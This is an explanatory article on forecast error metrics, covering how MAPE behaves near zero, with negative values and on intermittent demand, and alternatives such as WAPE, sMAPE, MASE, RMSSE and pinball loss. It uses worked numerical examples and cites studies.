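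Small values also make large percentage errors unavoidable. Tichy points out that being 10% off on a product that sells ten units a day is sometimes bad luck even with a perfect forecast, while being 10% off at 10,000 units a day suggests a real problem. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent purchases, forecasting the true average every day will miss by an average of 2.5 units for the slow product, or 25% of its average sales. For the fast product, the average miss is about 80 units, or 0.8%. A MAPE target of 10% would therefore be impossible to meet for the slow product and very easy for the fast one.

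### What software does with a zero

Programs that calculate MAPE need a rule for zeros, and the rules differ a lot. In scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, *mean_absolute_percentage_error* replaces a zero denominator with a tiny constant. Its documentation gives an example with actual values of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The result is 112,589,990,684,262.48 as a fraction, or a hundred times that as a percentage, which implies a constant of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Without the zero, the MAPE of the other three forecasts is 11.4%.

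Keras, a neural network library, never divides by less than 10⁻⁷ when computing MAPE, according to *metric_mean_absolute_percentage_error*, Posit's documentation for the R version. On the same four forecasts, this rule gives a MAPE of 250,000 as a fraction, about 450 million times smaller than scikit-learn's result. TorchMetrics, another Python library, has the same kind of floor and takes the constant from scikit-learn, according to its page *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)*.

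Some researchers exclude zero values instead. *NSW-EPNews* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting Australian electricity prices, removes every period with a true price of zero before calculating MAPE.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose the shop had sold nothing in the fourth period, when model A forecast 12 units, model B forecast 2 and model C forecast 3.

| Rule for the zero | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
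|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the period | 2.1% | 10.1% | 3.6% | A |
| Divide by 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 billion % | 400 million % | 600 million % | B |
| Divide by 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ % | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ % | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ % | B |

With a tiny constant added to the denominator, MAPE depends almost entirely on the period whose actual value is zero, so the model that forecast closest to zero in that period ranks first. Dropping that period exactly reverses the order of the models. MAE uses all five periods without any special rule and ranks model C first, with 3.4 against 4.0 for A and 8.4 for B.

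Dropping the period is probably more dangerous in practice, because a MAPE of 2.1% looks excellent, while one of 2.4 billion percent is obviously a sign that something has gone wrong. The MAPE would still be 2.1% if model A had forecast 500 units for the day with no sales.

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is a common attempt to fix MAPE by dividing by the average of the forecast and the actual value. It rarely breaks down at zero, but Kolassa (2026) notes in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that it gives every forecast the same score of 2 when the actual value is zero.

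### Temperatures and negative prices

A percentage error only makes sense if zero means "none". A shop that sells 20 units has sold twice as many as one that sells 10, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* therefore limits MAPE to ratio-scaled data, meaning data with a true zero.

Changing the units of temperature can change which forecaster has the lower MAPE. Suppose the temperature is 1°C on one day and 20°C on the next. Forecaster P is 1°C too high on the cold day and exactly right on the warm day. Forecaster Q is exactly right on the cold day and 5°C too high on the warm day.

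| Forecaster | MAPE in Celsius | MAPE in Fahrenheit | MAE in Celsius | MAE in Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50.0% | 2.7% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Q | 12.5% | 6.6% | 2.5 | 4.5 |

For the same forecasts of the same weather, Q has a lower MAPE than P in Celsius but a higher one in Fahrenheit. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both forecasters' MAE by 1.8, so P has the lower MAE in either unit.

Negative values are another problem for MAPE. Wholesale electricity prices fall below zero when producers would rather pay buyers than shut down. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi, 2026) studied European markets in 2023 and 2024. To cover all the prices that occurred, it used a range of −€500 to €1,000 per megawatt-hour for Germany and −€200 to €300 for France.

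If the actual price is −€10 and the forecast is €10, dividing the absolute error of €20 by −€10 gives −200%, so a bad forecast would improve the average. Many definitions avoid this by dividing by the absolute value of the actual price, which gives 200%. The percentage still has little meaning, since an error of €10 counts as 1,000% when the price is −€1 and as 2% when it is −€500.

Koechlin and colleagues use MAE and RMSE to score both their price forecasts and their forecasts of the quantities of electricity that buyers and sellers offer at each price. They add MAPE for the quantities, but for prices they add a version of MAE relative to a naive forecast. Their paper doesn't explain the difference, but the choice is sensible because quantities have a true zero and don't go negative.

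### Which misses cost more

Writers on forecasting often call MAPE asymmetric, and several have got the direction wrong, partly because the word refers to different facts.

For a fixed actual value, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount have the same percentage error. If the shop sells 100 units, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10% off. Goodwin and Lawton made this point in 1999, according to *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight.

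A sales forecast can't sensibly go below zero, so a low forecast can be off by at most 100%, while a high forecast has no such limit. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is off by 200% and a forecast of 1,000 by 900%.

Swapping the forecast and the actual value also changes the percentage error. In an example that Hyndman takes from Makridakis (1993), an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100 give an error of 33%, while an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 150 give 50%. Both forecasts miss by 50 units, but the denominator is the actual value, which is smaller in the second case.

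Both the limit on low misses and the effect of swapping mean that MAPE penalises high forecasts more heavily than low ones. Hyndman and Koehler's 2006 paper stated the opposite, saying that the heavier penalty falls on positive errors. It falls on negative errors, because the error is the actual value minus the forecast, which is negative when the forecast is too high. In his blog post, Hyndman admits the mistake and guesses that they were thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error. He returned to the history in a 2025 article with the same title as the post in *Foresight*, a journal for business forecasters. In the same issue, the journal's editor notes that the heavier penalty on high forecasts may give people an incentive to forecast low.

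Papers still use the withdrawn wording. *Transfer Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2020) gives the "bigger penalty on positive errors" as one reason for preferring sMAPE. That would be correct if an error meant the forecast minus the actual value, but it is wrong under the usual definition, the actual value minus the forecast. Buczyński and colleagues, in their 2026 study of second-hand electronics, write that MAPE penalises under-forecasting more than over-forecasting, which is false under either definition.

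The slip matters to their argument because their company loses money when it overestimates what a phone will be worth. If MAPE penalised low forecasts more heavily, it would push the company towards overestimates. MAPE actually favours low forecasts, so it suits the business better than they thought.

Hyndman doesn't find the debate about symmetry very useful, because whether symmetry matters, and on which scale, depends entirely on the problem. But whether a metric favours low or high forecasts matters to someone who has to choose a forecast before knowing the outcome.

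### The best forecast under MAPE

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day*, used dice to warn companies against choosing forecasting methods, or rewarding forecasters, by MAPE. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%, the lowest possible. A forecast of 3.5 is off by 250% when the die shows 1, which accounts for more than half of its expected MAPE, whereas a forecast of 2 is never off by more than 100%.

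The general rule follows from the formula. If f(y) is the predictive density, which describes how likely each outcome y is, then the expected percentage error of a forecast x is

E[|Y − x| / Y] = ∫ |y − x| · f(y)/y dy

This is an expected absolute error in which each outcome has an extra weight of 1/y, so an outcome of 1 counts ten times as much as an outcome of 10. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to f(y)/y, as Gneiting shows. For the die, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and ⅙, which add up to 2.45. The running total from the lowest number passes half of that at 2, so the best forecast is 2.

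For the lognormal distribution the reweighting has a simple effect. Write the outcome as y = e^z, where z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Dividing by y means multiplying the density of z by e^(−z), and completing the square gives

exp(−(z − μ)²/2σ²) · exp(−z) ∝ exp(−(z − (μ − σ²))²/2σ²)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is a normal density with the same spread and a mean of μ − σ², so the best forecast under MAPE is e^(μ − σ²). With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this forecast is 0.37, compared with the median of 1 and the mean of 1.65 calculated earlier. The table gives the expected scores of four forecasts under this distribution.

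| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 100% | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| Best for MAPE, 0.37 | 68% | 1.32 | 2.51 |
| Median, 1.00 | 113% | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| Mean, 1.65 | 197% | 1.26 | 2.16 |

The forecast that minimises expected MAPE is 78% below the average outcome, and the actual value exceeds it 84% of the time. Even a forecast near zero has a better expected MAPE than the median or the mean. The company with 100 such products expects to sell 165,000 units in total, but if it added up its MAPE-minimising forecasts, it would plan for about 37,000.

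Minimising MAPE can also produce forecasts that don't add up. The 2022 commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* considers two series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The best MAPE forecast for each is only 0.693, so the two forecasts sum to 1.386. If the series are uncorrelated, the best MAPE forecast of their total is 2.674, almost twice as much. A company that minimised MAPE for each product and again for the total would therefore get product forecasts that badly disagree with its total forecast.

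In some cases MAPE has no best forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters: a statistician who knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean each day, an optimist who always forecasts 5, and a pessimist who always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error, written as a fraction, is 14,000, compared with 258,000 for the statistician and 1,396,000 for the optimist. The errors are this large because the asset's value, y, is often extremely close to zero. The average of 1/y is then infinite in theory, and lowering the forecast always improves the expected score. When Gneiting added a forecaster who always forecasts 0.0000000001, it scored 1.00, better than the other three.

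The pessimist also had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. But a forecaster who knows the metric is MAE can report the median, which is a useful number and cuts the error to 0.86. Under MAPE, the best forecast in this simulation is close to zero.

Companies can end up forecasting a reweighted median without intending to if they pick models by MAPE, tune a model's settings to minimise it or pay bonuses for a low one. Tichy warns that using MAPE to govern replenishment, the reordering of stock, leads to catastrophic stock levels. He makes this argument on a software vendor's blog without a measured case to support it, and companies usually hold some extra stock in case demand exceeds the forecast. Still, he is right about the direction of the error for products with small and erratic sales.

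### Sunspots

de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting*, came across the effect of small values in practice. They tested models on seven well-known series, including the yearly number of sunspots, which rises and falls in a cycle of roughly eleven years. In the table, C is a single neural network. C+C is one network whose errors a second network tries to predict and correct, and Q+C does the same with a quantum model in the first position. The scores come from data that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

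| Model | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q+C | 0.0109 | 0.0768 | 58.95% |
| C | 0.0105 | 0.0885 | 110.82% |
| C+C | 0.0044 | 0.0650 | 62.01% |

C+C has the lowest MSE by a wide margin and the lowest MAE, but Q+C has the lowest MAPE. de Carvalho and colleagues explain this by plotting how each model's error builds up over the test years. Dividing by the actual value shrinks errors at the peaks of the cycle and magnifies them in the valleys, so the MAPE total jumps in the valleys and hardly moves elsewhere. Q+C has the lowest MAPE because it forecast the lowest values better, though the researchers acknowledge that C+C follows the overall pattern of the series better.

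If the forecast is meant to prepare satellites or power grids for solar activity, the peaks matter most, but MAPE gives them the least weight. The disagreement between metrics also affected the main result. The proposed approach, Q+C, beats C+C on four of the seven series by MSE and MAE but on five by MAPE.

This evidence is limited because the test period for sunspots covers fewer than forty years, and all three metrics agree on the best of the three models in the other six series. The rescaling also complicates the result because it moves the zero that MAPE depends on. This probably made little difference for sunspots, since their numbers do fall to about zero. For the monthly air temperature in Nottingham, another of the series, the rescaled zero has no physical meaning, so the MAPE scores are hard to interpret.

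### When MAPE is a reasonable choice

MAPE is useful because it has no units and managers understand percentages immediately. Hyndman, who has long criticised the metric's variants, prefers the original MAPE to sMAPE, provided that MAPE makes sense for the data.

MAPE makes sense when actual values stay far from zero relative to the forecast uncertainty. Under a lognormal distribution, the size of its bias toward low forecasts depends only on σ. When σ is 0.1, about two thirds of outcomes fall within roughly 10% of the median.

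| Spread of outcomes (σ) | Best MAE forecast, below the mean by | Best MAPE forecast, below the mean by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 31.3% |
| 1.0 | 39.3% | 77.7% |

At a spread (σ) of 0.1, MAPE's tilt toward low forecasts is too small to matter for most purposes. In the electronics study, the best model of Buczyński and colleagues has a MAPE of 8.5% one year ahead, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.1. At a spread of 0.5, which is plausible for weekly sales of a single product in a single shop, the forecast that minimises MAPE is almost a third too low on average. MAPE is unlikely to be misleading if it is below about 10% for a good model and no single period dominates the average.

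Restricting MAPE to values away from zero doesn't completely remove its bias towards low forecasts. LiveHouse-TS (Wen et al.) applies this restriction and scores each model's median forecast. The forecast that minimises expected MAPE is below the median, so a model could score slightly better by reporting a value below its median.

The other condition is that costs must depend on the relative error. This is true for an investor who puts $1,000 into each of several shares, because a price forecast that is 10% too high costs $100 whether the share trades at $5 or $500. It is not true for a company that buys a fixed quantity of electricity. The 2020 review of electricity price forecasting notes that costs and profits in most electricity trading depend linearly on the price. An error of €5 per megawatt-hour therefore costs the same when the price is €10 as when it is €100, although the percentage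 error is ten times larger at €10. Most inventory decisions resemble the electricity example, since a shop that is 50 units short loses 50 sales however many it sells in total.

*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (2015) proposes an alternative to MAPE for measuring relative error, the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. Swapping the forecast and the actual value changes only the sign, so a forecast that is 1.5 times too high has the same size of error as one that is 1.5 times too low. Fitting a model by least squares on this measure makes it predict the geometric mean, which equals the median for lognormal data. In the example above, the prediction would be 1 instead of 0.37. In the article's simulations, where errors grow in proportion to the size of the series, the measure was far better than MAPE at picking the right model. It still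 requires values above zero, and a manager would find it harder to read than a percentage.

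## Series with many zeros

Unlike MAPE, MAE is defined for periods with no sales, but it has its own fault when a product often sells nothing. If more than half the periods have no sales, the forecast with the lowest expected MAE is zero in every period.

Forecasters call demand with many zeros intermittent. Spare parts are the usual example, and *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that they make up over half of all inventory. *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand* (Hyndman, 2006) recommended MASE for these series. But MASE is MAE divided by a naive forecast's error on past data. That divisor is the same for every model, so on a single series MASE ranks models exactly as MAE does and has the same fault.

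### Why zero gets the best MAE

Suppose weekly demand for a part is 0 units with probability 0.7 and 5 units with probability 0.3, so it averages 1.5 units. A stockist compares a forecast of 0 with a forecast of 1.5.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error (MAE) | Root of expected squared error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | √(0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 5²) = 2.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.1 | √(0.7 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 3.5²) = 2.29 |

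The two metrics pick opposite winners, and a stockist who follows MAE orders nothing and turns every customer away. For any forecast x between 0 and 5, the expected absolute error is

0.7x + 0.3(5 − x) = 1.5 + 0.4x

Each extra unit in the forecast therefore adds 0.4 to the expected error. The size of the occasional orders doesn't affect this figure, because the median would still be zero.

Leaving out the weeks with no sales makes MAPE computable but causes the opposite problem. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, note that many commercial packages do this. In the example, only the weeks with a demand of 5 would remain, so a forecast of 5 every week would have a MAPE of 0%, even though a stockist who followed it would order more than three times what customers buy.

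### A test on simulated data

Google trained TimesFM-3, a neural network with 330 million parameters released in August 2026, on more than a trillion data points so that it can forecast a new series without further training. Such models are hard to test on public data, because their training data may have included it. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a review of 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate models of this type. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

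Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory therefore generated their own series from nine known processes, which are formulas with a random element. Some of the processes fluctuate around a fixed level, while others have a trend, a seasonal pattern, a sudden jump or growth that levels off. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods), or 7,200 in all. Each method then forecast the next 12 periods. They wrote down the plan before making any forecasts, but added some simple benchmarks for intermittent demand after seeing the first results.

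In the intermittent process, a demand occurs with probability 0.3 in each period and averages five units, much like demand for the stockist's part. About 70% of the values are zero, so MAPE was undefined for every series. The table gives the other scores as ranges over the four lengths. RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
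| Mean of the history | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

At every length, TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than six specialist methods for intermittent demand. But a forecast of zero in every period had an even lower MASE, and the mean of the history beat both TimesFM-3 and the zero forecast on RMSSE.

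The bias column shows why. Ebrahim and colleagues calculate bias as the average of the forecast minus the actual value, divided by the naive forecast's error on the historical data, so a negative figure means that the forecasts were too low. TimesFM-3's forecasts were close to zero because the model outputs the median of its predictive distribution.

The model also outputs nine deciles, which are estimates of the values that demand will stay below with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the mean of these deciles as the forecast, without changing the model, the bias nearly disappeared. The advantage on MASE disappeared too, and the RMSSE fell to about the level of the historical mean. The four other neural models in the comparison also had low MASE and strong under-forecasting.

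Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) was also unhelpful. When the actual value is zero, it gives every positive forecast the same score, while Ebrahim and colleagues count a forecast of exactly zero as perfect. The naive forecast often repeats a zero, so it had by far the best sMAPE of the six methods in the original plan (84% to 87%), although it had the worst RMSSE.

### How far RMSE helps

If the stockist needs to know average demand, RMSE is the better metric because the mean minimises it. For this reason, the organisers of the M5 competition, a retail sales forecasting contest with many intermittent series, scored point forecasts by RMSSE, and Li and colleagues also use it.

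RMSE only weakly separates good forecasts from a forecast of zero, though. When orders are always the same size and arrive with probability p in each period, forecasting the true average gives an RMSE √(1 − p) times that of forecasting zero. The average's RMSE is 16% lower when p is 0.3, but only 5% lower when p is 0.1. Estimation error can easily erase this advantage when the average is estimated from a handful of orders.

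This may explain a result in Teunter and Duncan's *Forecasting Intermittent Demand* (2006), which tested forecasting methods on 5,000 of the UK Royal Air Force's spare parts, such as valves, diodes and screws. On average a part had one order a year, and order sizes ranged from 1 unit to 1,330. The paper included a forecast of zero as a benchmark that any sensible method ought to beat. The zero forecast had the lowest MAE, 1.58 against 2.90 for the next best method, and the lowest RMSE, 5.86 against 6.00.

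Teunter and Duncan explain how a forecast of zero can score well using a part that has no demand in nine months out of ten and a demand of 10 units in the other. A forecast of zero has an MAE of 1, while the correct average of 1 unit a month has an MAE of 1.8. They say the same argument applies to RMSE to a lesser extent, but in their example the average has the lower RMSE, 3.00 against 3.16 for zero. Estimation error is a more likely reason for a zero forecast to do better on RMSE.

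A part might be ordered in one month out of twelve on average, with each order equally likely to be for 4 units or 20, so that demand averages 1 unit a month. Exponential smoothing, the method the air force was using, moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value (0.15 in Teunter and Duncan). If demand in different months is independent, the RMSE is 4.04 for a forecaster who knows the true average, 4.16 for a forecast of zero and 4.20 for exponential smoothing. The smoothed forecast is right on average, but it jumps after each order and then decays, and this variation makes its RMSE slightly higher than that of a forecast of zero.

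Prestwich and colleagues found RMSE more dependable than MAE when they simulated 100,000 periods of demand. They compared exponential smoothing and a zero forecast with a version of Croston's method, which forecasts the size of orders and the interval between them separately, then divides the size by the interval. MAE ranked the zero forecast first on three of four demand patterns. MSE ranked Croston's method first and the zero forecast last on all four.

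They nevertheless advise against MSE because it ranked exponential smoothing ahead of Croston's method on a fifth pattern, where periods with and without demand came in streaks. This objection is weak. They assumed from the start that any sound metric must rank Croston's method first, because practitioners have long used it. But when demand comes in streaks, a recent order makes another one more likely, so a method that reacts to recent demand should forecast better. They propose comparing forecasts with the underlying average demand instead of actual demand, but this would penalise a method for following the streaks, and the underlying average is unknown in real data.

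### Bias and stock

An easy safeguard is to report bias alongside accuracy. The simplest measure of bias is the mean error, which averages the errors with their signs kept. In the stockist's example, the zero forecast has a mean error of 1.5 units a week, equal to average demand, while the forecast of the average has a mean error of zero. Bias can't replace an accuracy metric, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

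Bias also ignores timing. For a stockist, a shortage that lasts ten weeks is worse than one that lasts a week, and the periods-in-stock measure takes this into account. It imagines a warehouse that receives the forecast quantity in every period and ships the actual demand. The stock left at the end of each period, negative if there is a shortage, is then added up over all periods:

PIS = Σᵢ Σₜ₌₁ⁱ (ŷₜ − yₜ)

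With a forecast of zero, the stockist's shortage grows by an average of 1.5 units a week, reaching 18 units after 12 weeks. The weekly shortages add up to 117, or 78 times average weekly demand. Ebrahim and colleagues also divide their totals by average demand, and report −91 to −81 for the zero forecast and −81 to −74 for TimesFM-3's median, but only −10 to −4 for the mean of its deciles.

Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020) point out in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* that surpluses and shortages can cancel in this measure. Five spare units in one period and five missing in another give a perfect score. Their alternative uses the same imaginary warehouse but penalizes both errors, with one cost for each unit held in stock for a period and another for each unit that customers are waiting for.

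They illustrate it with an order for 8 units in period 9. Model A forecasts all 8 units, but one period early. Model B forecasts only 4 units, also one period early, and leaves the other 4 units unfilled.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| RMSE | 3.02 | 2.39 |
| Stock-based cost | 0.14 | 2.00 |

MAE and RMSE are both worse for model A because they count its timing error twice, once for the forecast in period 8 and once for the missing forecast in period 9. In the warehouse, the only consequence is that 8 units wait for one period.

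The stock-based cost depends on the prices chosen for storage and shortage. Martin and colleagues weight a missing unit three times as heavily as a stored one. Their figures imply that model A has the lower cost unless a stored unit costs more than nine times as much as a missing one, so the choice of prices hardly matters here, though it could decide the ranking in closer cases.

Teunter and Duncan also used each forecast to set stock levels, adding a safety margin based on the forecast's RMSE to expected demand over the delivery time. They then checked how many orders the stock would have met on time. The zero forecast did worst and the Croston-type methods did best, despite having the highest MAEs. At first, every method fell short of the target service level. The calculations left out the fact that a delivery period starts when a customer places an order, so demand in its first month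 is never zero. This problem would not have been visible in monthly forecast errors, and correcting it for Croston's method brought service much closer to the target.

Because the average part in their data took nine months to arrive, another possible remedy is to score forecasts of total demand over the delivery time. In the stockist's example, total demand over nine weeks averages 13.5 units and has a median of 15. It is zero only 4% of the time, so a forecast of zero no longer has the lowest MAE. However, this leaves little test data, since two years of monthly records contain only two non-overlapping nine-month totals.

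### Pinball loss

A stockist rarely wants the mean or the median. The practical question is how much to keep so that, say, 90% of the time there is enough, and the answer is a quantile of the predictive distribution. Pinball loss scores forecasts of quantiles. For a quantile level q, such as 0.9, the loss for a forecast x and an actual value y is

q(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − q)(x − y) if y < x

At a level of q = 0.9, each unit of shortage adds 0.9 to the quantile loss and each surplus unit adds 0.1, which suits a product for which a lost sale is nine times as expensive as an unsold unit. The best forecast is the q-quantile, the value that demand stays at or below with probability q, by the same reasoning that makes the median the best forecast under absolute error. At a level of 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the best forecast is the median.

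In the stockist's example, the expected pinball loss at the 0.9 level is 1.35 for a forecast of 0 (0.3 × 0.9 × 5) and 0.35 for a forecast of 5 (0.7 × 0.1 × 5), so the stockist should keep five units. Below a level of 0.7, zero is the best forecast.

Averaging the loss over several quantile levels scores the whole distribution, so the evaluator does not have to choose between the mean and the median. Ebrahim and colleagues averaged it over the nine deciles and scaled it like MASE. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 scored 0.288 to 0.325, about 15% better than general-purpose statistical methods, whose distributions gave some probability to negative demand. The deciles of each series' own history did slightly better, at 0.282 to 0.314. However, the simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, which favours methods that only summarise the past.

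The choice of quantile levels matters more when a series has many zeros. In the stockist's example, every quantile below the 0.7 level is zero, so most of the nine deciles hardly test a forecaster's knowledge of demand. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) therefore scores only levels from 0.5 to 0.99. *fable.intermittent* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting methods, also leaves out levels below the median, because the forecasts there are zero for most series. The air force wanted service levels above 90%, but TimesFM-3 outputs no quantile above 90%, so an average over its deciles leaves out the part of the distribution a military stockist needs most.

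## Comparing accuracy across series of different sizes

A company that forecasts sales of 5,000 products has a separate MAE for each, but usually wants one number for overall accuracy. MAPE can provide it because a 10% error on paint sold by the litre can be averaged with a 10% error on nails sold by the box. MAE and RMSE can't be averaged this way because both are scale-dependent.

Pooling errors from series of different sizes causes problems even when the units match. Suppose a shop sells about 5,000 units a week of one product and 50 of another, and two models forecast both.

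| Product | Average weekly sales | Model D's MAE | Model E's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 250 | 300 |
| Small | 50 | 25 | 5 |

Model D's MAE is 5% of average sales on the large product and 50% on the small one, while model E's is 6% and 10%. Yet the plain average of the MAEs is lower for D, at 137.5 against 152.5 for E. Even if E forecast the small product perfectly, its average would still be 150.

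If the shop instead counts the large product in pallets of 100 units, D's average becomes 13.75 and E's becomes 4, so E ranks ahead of D even though the forecasts are the same.

MAPE becomes very large when actual values are near zero, and it favours low forecasts, so forecasters have looked for other ways to compare accuracy across series of different sizes. R² is also unit-free, but it has its own problems on time series. The common substitutes for MAPE divide the errors by a quantity that varies less than a single period's actual value.

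### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE, or WMAPE) divides the total absolute error by total sales:

WAPE = Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / Σ yₜ

In the earlier shop example, sales over the five periods add up to 400 units. Model A's absolute errors add up to 18, model B's to 40 and model C's to 15, so their WAPEs are 4.5%, 10% and 3.75%. WAPE ranks the models in the same order as MAE, as it always does on a single series. WAPE is an average of the percentage errors weighted by sales. The period with sales of 2 units gets a weight of 2/400, so model A's 500% error there adds only 2.5 percentage points to its WAPE.

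WAPE is a percentage that managers can understand, and it is defined as long as something was sold. It needs several test periods, though, because with only one it is the same as MAPE. Averaging one-month WAPEs over many products therefore has the same faults as MAPE.

There are two ways to apply WAPE to several products, and they can rank models differently. Dividing the total error on both products by their total sales gives 5.4% for model D and 6.0% for model E, so the large product again determines the ranking. Averaging the two products' separate WAPEs gives 27.5% for D and 8% for E. The first method makes sense if a missing unit costs the shop about the same for either product, but not if the products are measured in different units, such as litres and boxes.

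WAPE also works poorly for series with a strong trend. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, warn that it assumes a stable mean, and Hewamalage and colleagues criticise competitions and papers that treat division by the mean as a general fix for differences in scale. If a model always misses by 50 units while weekly sales grow from 100 to 1,000, its WAPE falls from 50% to 5%, and the company would think its forecasting had improved tenfold.

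### sMAPE

The full formula for symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is:

sMAPE = (100%/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / [(|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|)/2]

According to *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017), J. Scott Armstrong proposed sMAPE as a simple fix for MAPE. Its denominator grows with the forecast, so no single error can exceed 200%. This reduces the distortion from small actual values but does not remove it. Model A's score falls from a MAPE of 101.6% to an sMAPE of 30.2%, but the fourth period still accounts for 95% of the total, and A still ranks behind B (8.5%) and C (11.1%).

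Goodwin and Lawton pointed out in 1999 that sMAPE isn't symmetric in the ordinary sense, since it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. The table shows this for actual sales of 100 units.

| Forecast | Percentage error | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 150 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |

If the actual value is 100, sMAPE scores a forecast of 50 worse than a forecast of 150, even though both miss by 50 units. It gives forecasts of 50 and 200 the same score because both miss by a factor of two. sMAPE is therefore symmetric in ratios, and whether that is a defect depends on whether the cost of an error follows ratios or units.

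The best forecast also differs between MAPE and sMAPE. For the roll of a fair die, a forecast of 2 has the lowest expected MAPE, but a forecast of 4, which is above the average roll of 3.5, has the lowest expected sMAPE. For a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric in ratios around its median, the best sMAPE forecast is exactly the median, as it is for MAE. For other distributions, the best sMAPE forecast has no simple description, so forecasters can't easily tell what to report.

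Negative values cause further problems. Some versions of the formula leave out the absolute values in the denominator, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* shows that the "absolute" error can then be negative. With the absolute values included, every forecast with the wrong sign scores 200%, so if the actual value is −1, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 get the same score.

### MASE and RMSSE

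A forecast can have a small percentage error and still be useless. Chen and colleagues describe a published model of share prices with an average error of 1.3%. The price moved by only about 1.2% on an average day, so repeating the previous day's price would have been more accurate.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006, builds this comparison into the metric through its denominator, the naive forecast's average error on the historical data:

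MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

Here T is the number of historical periods, and the sum runs over periods m + 1 to T. The lag m is 1 for the plain naive forecast and the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data, for the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

Suppose the shop sold 90, 110, 95, 105, 85 and 100 units in the six periods before the test. The changes from one period to the next were 20, 15, 10, 20 and 15, which average 16. Model A's MASE is therefore 3.6/16, or 0.23.

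The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) applies the same scaling to squared errors. It divides the test MSE by the naive forecast's historical MSE, here 270, and takes the square root. The table compares the four substitutes.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 4.5% | 10.0% | 3.75% | C |
| sMAPE | 30.2% | 8.5% | 11.1% | B |
| MASE | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.19 | C |
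| RMSSE | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.38 | A |

WAPE and MASE give the same ranking of the models as MAE, RMSSE gives the same ranking as RMSE, and sMAPE here gives the same ranking as MAPE. The divisor in MASE and RMSSE is fixed before the test period begins, so the best forecast is still the median under MASE, as under MAE, and the mean under RMSSE, as under RMSE.

Suppose the naive forecast's historical errors averaged 500 units for the large product and 10 units for the small one. Model D's scaled errors are then 0.5 and 2.5, which average 1.5. Model E's are 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.55. Model E has the lower average, and counting in pallets instead of units wouldn't change either figure.

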